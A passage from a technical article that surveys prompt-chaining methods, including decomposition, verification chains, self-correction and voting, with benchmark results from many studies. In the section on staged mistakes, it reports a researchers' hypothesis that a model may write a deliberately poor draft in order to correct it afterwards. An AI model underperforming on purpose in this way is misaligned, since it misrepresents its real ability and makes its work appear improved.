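|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Joining the last letters of 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, length split | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| DROP, football passages | 59.6 | 73.4 |
| DROP, other passages | 74.8 | 82.5 |
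| GSM8K, one worked example | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| GSM8K, tuned prompts | 68.6 | 68.0 |

SCAN is a set of commands to translate into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In its length split, the test commands need longer action sequences than the training commands. Least-to-most prompting first breaks a command such as "look opposite right thrice after walk" into "look opposite right", "look opposite right thrice" and "walk". It then translates the pieces in order, building on the earlier translations. Least-to-most and the method it was compared with used the same 14 translation examples. Only least-to-most also had examples of splitting, so the difference of more than 80 points comes from the splitting and the extra calls it led to.

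The length split remained hard for models trained on it. According to *ALTA* (2024), no transformer had reliably solved it without a symbolic breakdown of the task or training data produced with a symbolic system. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), the accuracy of trained models still fell as the required output grew longer. Neither paper tested a current reasoning model with a plain prompt, so they don't show whether such a model needs least-to-most prompting for SCAN.

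On the GSM8K maths problems, least-to-most prompting had almost no advantage overall, and none with carefully tuned prompts. It helped most on problems that needed at least five steps, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2%, even though the worked example had only two steps. This fits the pattern in the letter and SCAN tasks, where least-to-most helped most when the test problems were longer than the examples.

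Splitting a question can also help a model pick the right fact from a passage. In one example from DROP, a set of questions about numbers in passages, a man named Killigrew married Catherine in 1566 and another woman in 1590. The question asks how many years after her marriage Catherine died. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model used the date of the second marriage and answered 7. With least-to-most prompting, the first subquestion was when Catherine married. The model found 1566 and subtracted it from 1583, the year she died, to get the correct answer, 17.

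### A separate prompt for each kind of step

Least-to-most prompting uses the same set of worked examples for solving every subquestion. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a separate prompt, called a handler, for each kind of subtask. Another prompt, the decomposer, has the model choose the next subquestion and name the handler that should answer it. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes text between the decomposer and the handlers.

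Suppose the task is to give the initials of "Ada Lovelace" with a space between them. The decomposer first writes a request for the words in the name, addressed to a splitting handler. The controller sends that handler only the request, receives a list of two words, and adds the list to the decomposer's prompt. The decomposer then requests the first letter of each word, and the controller makes one call for each word. A third handler joins the letters. The decomposer then writes an end-of-questions marker, and the controller returns the last answer, "A L".

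The decomposer writes each subquestion after receiving the previous answer, so it can adapt the plan, whereas least-to-most prompting fixes the list of subquestions at the start. A handler can also be a search engine, a piece of code or another decomposer. To reverse a long list of words, for example, the decomposer can split the list in half and call itself on each half until the pieces are short enough for chain-of-thought.

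Khot and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, another GPT-3 model, on joining the letters at a given position in several words. With separate handlers, its accuracy stayed close to 100% as the number of words grew to five. Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting did worse, even with prompts that spelled out the same detailed procedure. Since the written steps were roughly the same, the comparison shows that, for this model at least, separate prompts taught the difficult subtask better than one long prompt did. In tests that also used document search, decomposition beat a single search on the original question in every setting except Codex on HotpotQA, where the two were about equal.

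### Restricting what a step can use

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each step of a logical argument into two calls to a language model. The selection call receives the question and a list of facts, and picks the few facts needed for the next step. The inference call receives only those facts, without the question, and writes what follows from them. The program adds the new statement to the list and repeats both calls.

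In one example from Creswell and colleagues, the question is what colour Greg is. The model first selects the facts that Brian is a lion and Brian is white, and infers that lions are white. It then combines this with the fact that Greg is a lion, and infers that Greg is white. When the model wrote its selections freely, it often invented facts, so Creswell and colleagues had it score every fact on the list and took the one with the highest probability, repeating this when a step needed several facts. They designed these restrictions partly to make the final answer depend on the visible steps. The program stops after a fixed number of rounds and takes the last inference as the answer. They left a better stopping rule to future work.

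On ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.8% with selection-inference, 41.3% with chain-of-thought and 2.9% when answering directly. The 2.9% greatly understates the model's ability, because it had to write the exact answer expected. It scored 57.3% when it answered directly by choosing from the given options, although guessing is also easier in that format. Chain-of-thought is the fairer comparison, and selection-inference beat it by about 17 points. A model 40 times larger scored 44.0% with chain-of-thought.

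All these chains follow one line of steps, but a program can also explore several. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied this to the Game of 24, in which a player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. One call proposes possible next steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, and other calls rate each new position as sure, maybe or impossible. The program keeps the five best positions and repeats, for three steps in all. GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games this way, compared with 4% for chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought reached 49% when a game counted as solved if any of 100 sampled answers was right. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that such a search uses a lot of computation.

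### What stronger models changed

By 2025, the leading models gained little when someone else split a factual question for them. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets, including Bamboogle. They checked every decomposition by hand, so faulty decompositions could not explain poor results. Each model answered the original question, then answered it with the whole plan in one prompt, and then answered the subquestions in separate calls.

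On Bamboogle, Qwen2.5-72B scored 31.7% on the original questions, 58.5% with the plan in one prompt, and 61.0% with separate calls. GPT-5.1 started at 84.6% and gained only 3.2 points with the single prompt and 2.4 with separate calls. The model reasoned before it replied, so these small gains are what an outside plan added to its own reasoning.

Separate calls could lower scores. On FRAMES, one of the harder datasets, GPT-5.1's score fell by 0.3 points with the plan in one prompt and by 6.5 with separate calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by 0.3 points with one prompt and fell by 6.8 with separate calls. Both conditions used the same plan, but each separate call contained only its own subquestion, with any earlier answers inserted into it.

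### Who writes the subquestions, and how small they should be

A person can write the subquestions once if every input needs the same steps, as in Lazarev's digest chain. Code can produce them if the split follows a mechanical rule, such as taking a list one word at a time. Otherwise the model has to write them. This is more flexible, but *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) points out that the splits can be unstable or poor. As a compromise, a person often outlines the main stages and the model fills in the detail.

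Who writes the split matters more for some tasks than for others. Zhou and colleagues found that almost every GSM8K problem that least-to-most got wrong became solvable when a person supplied the split. On DROP, a bad split caused only four of the 20 failures they examined, while 13 came from a wrong answer to a subquestion and three from errors in the answer key. They also found that examples of splitting transfer poorly between subjects. Examples of maths problems do not show a model that it can split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" by comparing dates.

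A step is small enough when the model can do it reliably. Text-davinci-002 had trouble finding the letter at a given position in a word, so Khot and colleagues split that subtask further into listing the letters with their positions and then picking the right one. On an artificial reading test, giving each type of question its own handler worked only slightly better than using one handler for all. Yao and colleagues add that a step should be large enough to judge, since nobody can tell from a single token whether a solution is going well.

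Models that choose their own steps may also take too many. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), unnecessary steps were most common on questions that left it unclear when the reasoning was complete, reaching 70% for one small model. On questions where one fact leads directly to the next, the figure stayed below 20%. A fixed list of subquestions, as in least-to-most, keeps a chain from continuing too long, but also from adding a step that the list left out.

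### What each step passes on

Least-to-most prompting includes the whole history in every prompt, while decomposed prompting sends a handler only its own question. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much withholding the original problem hurts performance. They ran the same chains on 21 models of up to 24 billion weights. In one version, each call after the first received only the previous call's output. In the other, it also received the original problem.

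The largest difference in Bu and colleagues' main tests was for Gemma-3-12B on the competition problems of MATH-500, where a chain of four calls scored 15.0% when it could not reread the original problem and 55.5% when it could. A single chain-of-thought call scored 79.5%, higher than the chain in either case. On another maths test, accuracy did not improve when they replaced the words of the problem with blanks, so the extra length of the prompts was not what helped. The newer Gemma-4-12B still lost 37.0 points on MATH-500 when it could not reread the problem.

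Much of the loss depended on the instruction in one prompt. In a chain of three calls, Gemma-3-12B's score fell by 36.5 points when the prompt asked it to list the numerical quantities and the question. The drop was only 7.0 points when the prompt asked it to include every relationship between the quantities, and 4.5 when the prompt asked for the same content in prose. The ferry problem shows why. A list containing 14:50, 2 hours 35 minutes, 20 past and 45 minutes has all the right numbers, but it doesn't give a later call the information to determine whether the 45 minutes belong to the bus or to the ferry.

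If only one later call can receive the original problem again, it should be one that comes after the summary that drops details. In a chain where the second call wrote such a summary, giving the problem to the third call recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points that Gemma-3-12B regained when every call received it. Giving it to the second call, which dropped the details again, made the result slightly worse. The chains were hand-written for maths problems, so the size of the loss may differ on other tasks.

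*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) describes a three-call chain for two-step questions. The first call answers the first subquestion, and the second call answers the second subquestion with the first answer inserted into it. The third call receives both subquestions with their answers and returns the final answer. The paper reports that in up to 18% of cases, a model answered both subquestions correctly but still got the full question wrong, and the third call addresses this failure.

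### Reading the output

Code has to find the answer in each reply before passing it to the next prompt. One prompt in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tells the model to put every subquestion between tags. Zhou and colleagues kept their prompts short by having the model write SCAN actions in Python notation, such as `"LOOK" * 3`, which a script then expanded.

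Errors in extracting a model's answer can be mistaken for errors in its reasoning. Many early chain-of-thought tests searched the reply for the words "answer is" and took the number that followed, so they marked correct solutions wrong if they ended differently. Khot and colleagues replaced that search with a second call that read the reasoning and returned the answer. With the reasoning prompt unchanged, accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. The gain on GSM8K was far larger than any that least-to-most prompting achieved there, so it is worth checking how a study extracted its answers before crediting a chain with better reasoning.

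### Questions that resist splitting

Some subquestions make no sense without their context. "When does she leave?" is clear in a prompt that mentions Ana and the library, but a handler that receives only those four words cannot answer it. Decomposed prompting reduces the problem by copying earlier answers into later questions, so that "Where was this person born?" becomes a question about a named person. This works when the next step needs only a name or number from an earlier answer, but fails when it also depends on a condition stated elsewhere, such as the passenger's ticket being valid only on certain buses.

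Other questions have no easier parts. When Zhou and colleagues asked the model to split a question about how many cities a French commander laid waste to on the way to Constantinople, it only rephrased the question. The second call then has the same problem to solve.

A problem can also have obvious steps but no way to tell in advance which to choose. In the Game of 24, a player given 4, 9, 10 and 13 can start with 13 − 9 = 4, then take 10 − 4 = 6 and finish with 4 × 6 = 24. Starting with 4 + 9 = 13 looks just as reasonable, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. About 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step. Creswell and colleagues saw a similar difficulty in long logical proofs, where picking the right first facts requires some idea of the whole proof.

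## Can a later prompt get a model to correct its earlier answer?

A review chain drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, often using the same model for all three steps. The approach is appealing because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether it works for reasoning, and much of the disagreement depended on whether the model had any outside information about its mistakes.

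### Draft, criticise, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built a review chain from three prompt templates. With x for the task, the first round is

y₀ ~ p(· | T₁(x))

f₀ ~ p(· | T₂(x, y₀))

y₁ ~ p(· | T₃(x, y₀, f₀))

where y₀ is the draft, f₀ the criticism and y₁ the revision. The program then puts y₁ into the criticism template and repeats the cycle, up to four times, or until the criticism indicates that nothing needs changing. Each revision prompt includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms, so that the model can avoid repeating old mistakes.

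In one of their examples, the task is to write code that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The draft loops through every number. The criticism is that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, and the revision uses the formula. In the train problem, a draft might give the 17:20 bus. A good criticism would be that the train arrives at 17:25, after that bus has left, and the revision would give the 18:20. If the second call returns "everything looks good", the revision process ends with the wrong bus.

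The gains varied greatly by task. These are some of the scores for GPT-4:

| Task | One call | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Writing a sentence that includes 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The conversation scores show how often judges preferred each version, and the other scores are percentages from automatic tests. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT gained almost nothing in maths either. About a quarter of ChatGPT's first answers to the maths problems were wrong, but its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, so most of the wrong answers must have passed review.

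### Checking facts without the draft

When a model's context includes its earlier draft, the model tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt chain meant to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, by hiding the draft from the model during checking.

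Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York City. The first call returns a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The second call receives the list and writes a checking question about each person, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" Separate calls answer these questions without the list in their context, and return Chicago, New York and Boston. The final call receives the original list, the questions and the answers, and writes a new list without Clinton or Bloomberg.

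Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several ways of checking with Llama 65B on 56 questions like this one. When the model didn't check its draft, 17% of the names it listed were correct. This rose to 29% when one call wrote and answered the checking questions with the draft in the prompt. It reached 36% when a separate call answered all the questions without the draft, and 32% when each question had its own call. On a harder set of lists, the figures were 12%, 15%, 21% and 22%, in the same order. Leaving the draft out of the prompt helped on both sets, but giving each question its own call made no consistent difference.

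Much of the improvement came from deleting names. In the version that reached 36%, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Hiding the draft also cannot supply a fact the model lacks. If the model has learned the wrong birthplace, it may give the same wrong answer in a fresh context. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this objection and recommends checking answers against outside documents.

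### The dispute over reasoning

Other early studies had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. The program compared each answer with the correct one and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the chains with this help and without it. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with two rounds of review in the column without the key:

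| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed without the key | Reviewed with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

If experimenters use the answer key to request revisions only when the model is wrong, the model keeps all its correct answers, and each request reveals that the previous answer was wrong. On a multiple-choice test such as CommonSenseQA, even a model that guessed at random on each new attempt would improve its score.

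When asked to review its GSM8K answers without an answer key, GPT-3.5 changed more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so asking a model to look for problems can push it towards one of them.

The size of the harm depended on the model and the prompt. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 36.5% with the default criticism prompt. GPT-4-Turbo's fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. That test used 200 questions, so the drop is a single question. The results show that these models didn't benefit from reviewing their own reasoning, but they don't show that review always does serious damage.

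Huang and colleagues also questioned one of Self-Refine's gains outside reasoning. On a task that required including many given concepts, Self-Refine's later prompts described the requirements more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%. Adding the original review steps lowered the score to 75.1%. Part of the apparent benefit of review had come from instructions that the first prompt should have included.

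### How revision can lower accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A review then repairs a quarter of the wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the right ones:

| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong before review | 5 | 15 |

When the model reviews its 100 answers, it corrects five of the 20 wrong ones but changes eight of the 80 right ones to wrong, so its score falls from 80 to 77. The model is more likely to correct a wrong answer (25%) than to spoil a right one (10%), but it starts with four times as many right answers.

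Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. If a is the accuracy before review, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

If review repairs 25% of wrong answers (r = 0.25) and spoils 10% of right ones (h = 0.10), it helps only when the model's initial accuracy is below r/(r + h), or about 71%. A model that started at 40% would rise to 51%. As models improve, reviewers have to spoil a smaller share of right answers just to avoid lowering accuracy. One reasoning model in Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly. Review repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled only 2.5% of the right ones, but that was 31 answers, so the total fell by four.

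*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found a related pattern within a single test, HotpotQA, by sampling several answers to each question. On questions of medium difficulty, asking the model to reflect helped when most of the sampled answers were wrong, but often did harm when at least half were right.

Zhang tested 29 models with publicly available weights, including both ordinary chat models and reasoning models. Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from given correlations. So the newer evidence doesn't support a general rule that review hurts reasoning.

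The largest gain on GSM8K was for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after review corrected 381 answers and spoiled 44. But the same model scored 79.3% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt in an earlier test by He and colleagues, so a better first prompt would probably have helped much more than the review did.

### "Are you sure?"

A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information about the problem. The question may still suggest that the answer is wrong, since people seldom challenge answers they accept. If the model changes its answer for that reason, the change is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

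Zhang tested similar pressure on 11 models, using BoolQ questions and applying five follow-up instructions to the same first answers. Two instructions encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch if its earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness, and one was neutral. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral one lowered it least. The more strongly an instruction encouraged switching, the more harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones.

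Switching answers on yes-or-no questions is risky for a model that is usually right. If it is right 80% of the time and switches a tenth of its answers at random, then in every hundred answers it corrects two but gets eight more wrong, so its accuracy falls to 74%. A challenge improves accuracy only if the model switches more wrong answers than right ones.

But a prompt that makes the model too cautious can keep it from correcting wrong answers. In one GSM8K run, Zhang told OLMo-3-7B to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a specific contradiction. The same 533 answers were right before and after the review, and the model corrected none of the others, which made up more than half of the total.

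### Do models stage mistakes in order to correct them?

A single prompt can also ask for a draft, a criticism and a revision in one reply. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of prompt with a chain of three calls. The task was to summarise 100 news articles, each with a specific requirement, such as focusing on one topic or using bullet points. GPT-4 judged each result against a baseline summary that it had written in one call. GPT-4's summaries from the chain won 77 comparisons, tied 14 and lost 9, while those from the single prompt won 53, tied 29 and lost 18.

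Sun and colleagues suggested that the single prompt may lead a model to write a deliberately poor draft and then correct it, because the prompt mentions the coming criticism and revision. GPT-3.5's results were consistent with this. With the single prompt, its first drafts were slightly worse than in the chain, and its final summaries were only about as good as the chain's first drafts. Yet its criticisms scored 52 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness, compared with 25 in the chain. If the model had put the faults in deliberately, one would expect good criticism but little improvement in the result.

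GPT-4 fits the explanation less well. Its single-prompt drafts were slightly better than its drafts in the chain, winning 34 comparisons and losing 26. The chain may have done better for GPT-4 simply because each step ran in its own call. Length may also have influenced the judge, since the chain's final summaries were 54% longer than the one-call summaries and the single prompt's were 29% longer. The chain's summaries did worse than the one-call summaries on avoiding irrelevant information.

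Two postgraduate students compared the final summaries for 30 of the articles. They preferred the summary from GPT-4's chain in 14 cases and the one from its single prompt in 8, with 8 ties. This result also favors the chain, but less strongly than the automatic comparison did. The experiment gives a reason to prefer separate calls for drafting and reviewing, though staged mistakes remain one possible explanation for the difference.

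### Errors presented as someone else's

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't recognise the mistake or because it doesn't look for one. Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error either in the user's message or in a prefilled opening to the model's own reply. The tests ranged from trivial questions with a wrong answer to multi-step maths solutions with a faulty step.

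Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and a value of 1 (100%) means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average for 14 models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%, so they recovered only about a third as often when the error appeared to be their own as when it appeared elsewhere. Yet they had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%), also showed the gap.

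In a review chain, the program can copy the draft from the model's reply into the next prompt as text to examine. Errors are easier for the model to catch there than in its own reply, but the benefit is smaller for natural mistakes than for planted ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A separate call can get a model to check an answer it would otherwise have left unchecked, but the model may still be unable to recognise many real mistakes.

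The blind spot was small in reasoning models, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered from 91.6% of maths errors planted in its own reply and 88.9% of those in the user's message. Tsui attributes the difference between reasoning models and others to training data. The typical example in one dataset of reasoning traces contains 170 words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction, while the typical example in several ordinary fine-tuning datasets contains none. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without fine-tuning, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

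Reasoning models therefore do much of their correcting before a separate review begins. They often reach one solution and then try others within the same reply, but they correct errors less well in the later solutions. *FoE* (2026) found that true corrections made up 67.1% of responses to errors in the first solution, while fake corrections and refusals to correct were the main responses in later ones. In one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, reflection was 62.5% less frequent in the last solution than in the first.

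A further call to review the answer can still help some reasoning models. In Zhang's tests, review raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's GSM8K score by 6.5 points, correcting 130 answers and making 44 correct answers wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost four answers, but that result is harder to interpret because a 1,024-token limit cut off about half of its first attempts before it had finished reasoning. Zhang tested no commercial flagship models, so these results do not show how much a separate review would help the strongest current ones.

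### A thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, January 2026) reported much larger gains from a chain of three calls. The first call, the thesis, receives a multiple-choice question with the passages needed to answer it, and software forces the model to return one of the options. The second call, the antithesis, receives the same material plus the chosen option and explains which answer is correct. The third call, the synthesis, receives both earlier outputs and makes the final choice.

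For example, one question asks whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. The thesis gives *First for Women*. The antithesis uses the dates in the passages, 1844 and 1989, and gives *Arthur's Magazine*.

Candussio tested five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. The table gives percentages of correct answers for three of them before and after the basic version of the chain:

| Model | HotpotQA, comparing two things | HotpotQA, linking two facts | WikiHop |
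|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 53.4 → 80.7 | 52.1 → 87.9 | 12.7 → 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.7 → 88.1 | 66.5 → 88.9 | 16.9 → 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 → 87.2 | 49.8 → 91.9 | 12.4 → 37.7 |

The HotpotQA questions had only two options, so the first answers were often little better than guesses. The model had to give its first answer directly and could not write out any reasoning until the antithesis. On average across the three tests, the antithesis added 19 to 35 points, depending on the model, and the synthesis added only 0.6 to 2.5. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from reasoning about the question rather than from reviewing an earlier answer.

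The chain had only a small advantage on HotpotQA over a single chain-of-thought call, which is a fairer comparison. On WikiHop, which has more options and requires more facts, the advantage ranged from 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 15.6 for Gemma-2-2B. Candussio used the best-scoring version of the chain for each model and test, which favours the chain somewhat. A separate review may have helped some small models with the harder questions, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the jump from 53% to 81% suggests.

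### When a review is worth adding

Review is most worthwhile when something outside the model can detect an error, as code can by checking the arrival time in the train problem. Madaan and colleagues found that Self-Refine's gains in maths rose to more than 5 points when an outside source indicated which answers were incorrect. Models also corrected reasoning better when they were given the error's location, according to a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues cited in *AhaPro* (2026).

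Review can also work without outside help if checking an answer against the criterion is easier than producing the answer. Checking whether a sentence includes 30 given concepts is easier than writing the sentence, but checking a maths solution may require solving the problem again. The criticism should also be specific. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, Self-Refine scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. If the designer knows the criterion in advance, it belongs in the first prompt too, as the concept-writing task showed.

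A fresh context is useful when the draft is likely to mislead the reviewer. The checking call should leave out the draft but include the original question, since Bu and colleagues found that chains often did much worse when later calls could not reread it. For the train problem, a second call could work out the arrival time from the timetable without seeing the first answer, and code could compare the two times. A mismatch would show that at least one time is wrong, but a match would be weaker evidence that both are right, because the same model can make the same mistake twice.

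Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from a model's first response, including its confidence, whether a revision would help, so that the model could review only those answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no review, 72.3% when the model reviewed every answer and 86.0% when it reviewed only the answers selected by a classifier. On Corr2Cause, however, reviewing every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using its classifier prevented the entire gain. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the records do not confirm that training and test questions were always separate. A simpler first test is to run the review step on questions with known answers and count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong.

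## Does a chain beat one good prompt at the same cost?

One round of drafting, criticism and revision takes three model calls. If the revised answer is better than the draft, the criticism may have helped, but so may the extra computation, because models often do better with more attempts. A fair test therefore uses the same model and questions for both methods, includes the chain's steps in the single prompt, and gives both the same amount of computation.

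### A strong single prompt

A chain can look more effective than it is when compared with a weak single prompt. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B on 500 GSM8K maths problems. A direct request to solve each problem step by step scored 75.0%, while a two-call chain that solved the problem and then checked the solution scored 86.2%. Checking accounted for only 0.8 points of the 11.2-point difference, because the chain's first call scored 85.4% on its own. The second call corrected five answers and spoiled one. The first call's prompt evidently differed from the direct one, since it used an average of 376 tokens per problem and the direct prompt used 295.

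Prajapati and Mohite also tested a chain of five calls that restated the task, planned, solved, checked and judged. It scored 82.0% and used 3,098 tokens per problem. The first call of the two-call chain scored higher with about an eighth as many tokens.

The prompts inside a chain matter just as much. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the first call scored 95.1%. In the second call, the model was instructed to always present the final function, and it rewrote programs that already worked. It broke 51 of these and fixed four faulty ones, so the score fell to 66.5%. With a gentler checking prompt, the same two-call chain scored 96.3%.

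The single prompt should also contain the chain's steps. If it asks for a direct answer, only the chain is asked to write out its reasoning, which is the problem Ariel and colleagues found in chain-of-thought studies. *Are You Sure You're Positive?* (2025) reports preliminary experiments on finding the opinions in a text. Asking for each element in a separate call did no better than one prompt with numbered instructions, so the researchers kept the single prompt. Sun and colleagues found that a chain did better for summaries, although it also wrote longer ones.

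Cost is harder to equalise, because it has several measures. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, count calls, tokens and money. The price of a method is

cost = α₁ · (input tokens) + α₂ · (output tokens)

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices per token. A chain that rereads a long document makes few calls but reads many tokens, so it can look cheap by one measure and expensive by another. Wang and colleagues prefer to count tokens, which also reflect roughly how much computing a method needs.

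### Voting as the rival

Most equal-cost tests compare a chain with self-consistency. A program sends the same chain-of-thought prompt several times, with random sampling so that the replies differ, and returns the most common final answer. With yᵢ for the answer in the i-th of N replies, it returns

ŷ = the y for which Σ 1[yᵢ = y] is largest

where 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. For the train problem, five replies might give 18:20, 17:20, 18:20, 18:20 and 17:20, and the program would return 18:20. No call reads another call's output, so this is not a prompt chain, and all the calls can run at once.

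The early gains were large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, whose GSM8K score rose from 56.5% with one chain-of-thought reply to 74.4% with a vote among 40 replies.

Wang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which each question has its own probability p that a reply is correct. As the number of replies grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5. With five replies, the majority is right 68% of the time when p = 0.6 and 32% when p = 0.4. Real questions usually allow more than two answers, so a correct answer that appears in 30% of replies can still win if the wrong answers are scattered. But when a language model usually makes the same mistake on a question, adding replies makes that mistake more likely to win the vote.

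Voting also helps less when a model seldom errs. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that if a model solves 98% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt, one sample is enough for most of them. Voting can be wasteful with small models too. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote among five replies on every question with an ideal selector that used a vote only when it would help. In all 12 cases, the selector was more accurate, by a factor of 1.09 to 1.74, and used 23% to 30% of the computation. No such selector exists in practice, but a realistic one that relied on signals from a first reply still removed 36% to 79% of the computation. For an easy task, then, it may be fairer to compare a chain with one call than with a vote.

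### The early equal-budget tests

Wang and colleagues compared self-consistency with several more elaborate methods, mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used five sets of questions covering maths, common sense and facts from several passages, and allowed at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. One of the more elaborate methods was Reflexion, in which the model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again. Another was a debate in which six copies of the model answered, then read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds.

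Self-consistency beat both on every set except HotpotQA, where it did about as well. Reflexion was consistently the worst of the three. Self-consistency also beat least-to-most prompting in most settings, so much of that method's gain over a single reply may have come from using more compute. A program can combine the two by running a decomposition several times and voting on the results. On HotpotQA, the best result came from prompting the model to plan before solving, then voting on the answers.

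Debate stopped improving partly because the copies began to agree. Wang and colleagues found that answers became less varied as the rounds went on, while independent replies stayed varied. If most copies start with the same mistake, reading one another's answers may spread it. Later rounds also use more tokens, because every copy reads the growing discussion.

Tree of Thoughts was the exception. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 with tree search beat every other method by a wide margin, even after Wang and colleagues accounted for its compute, because the other methods soon stopped improving with more compute. With GPT-3.5, the same search did much worse than voting. The search depends on the model's ratings of partial solutions, so it helps only if those ratings distinguish promising ones from hopeless ones.

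### Newer models, equal budgets

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) repeats this kind of test on models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism takes seven calls, so the paper compares it with a vote among seven independent attempts. It also plots the accuracy of voting against compute for different numbers of samples, and counts a method as worthwhile only if it falls above that curve. Self-Refine and Reflexion both fell below it.

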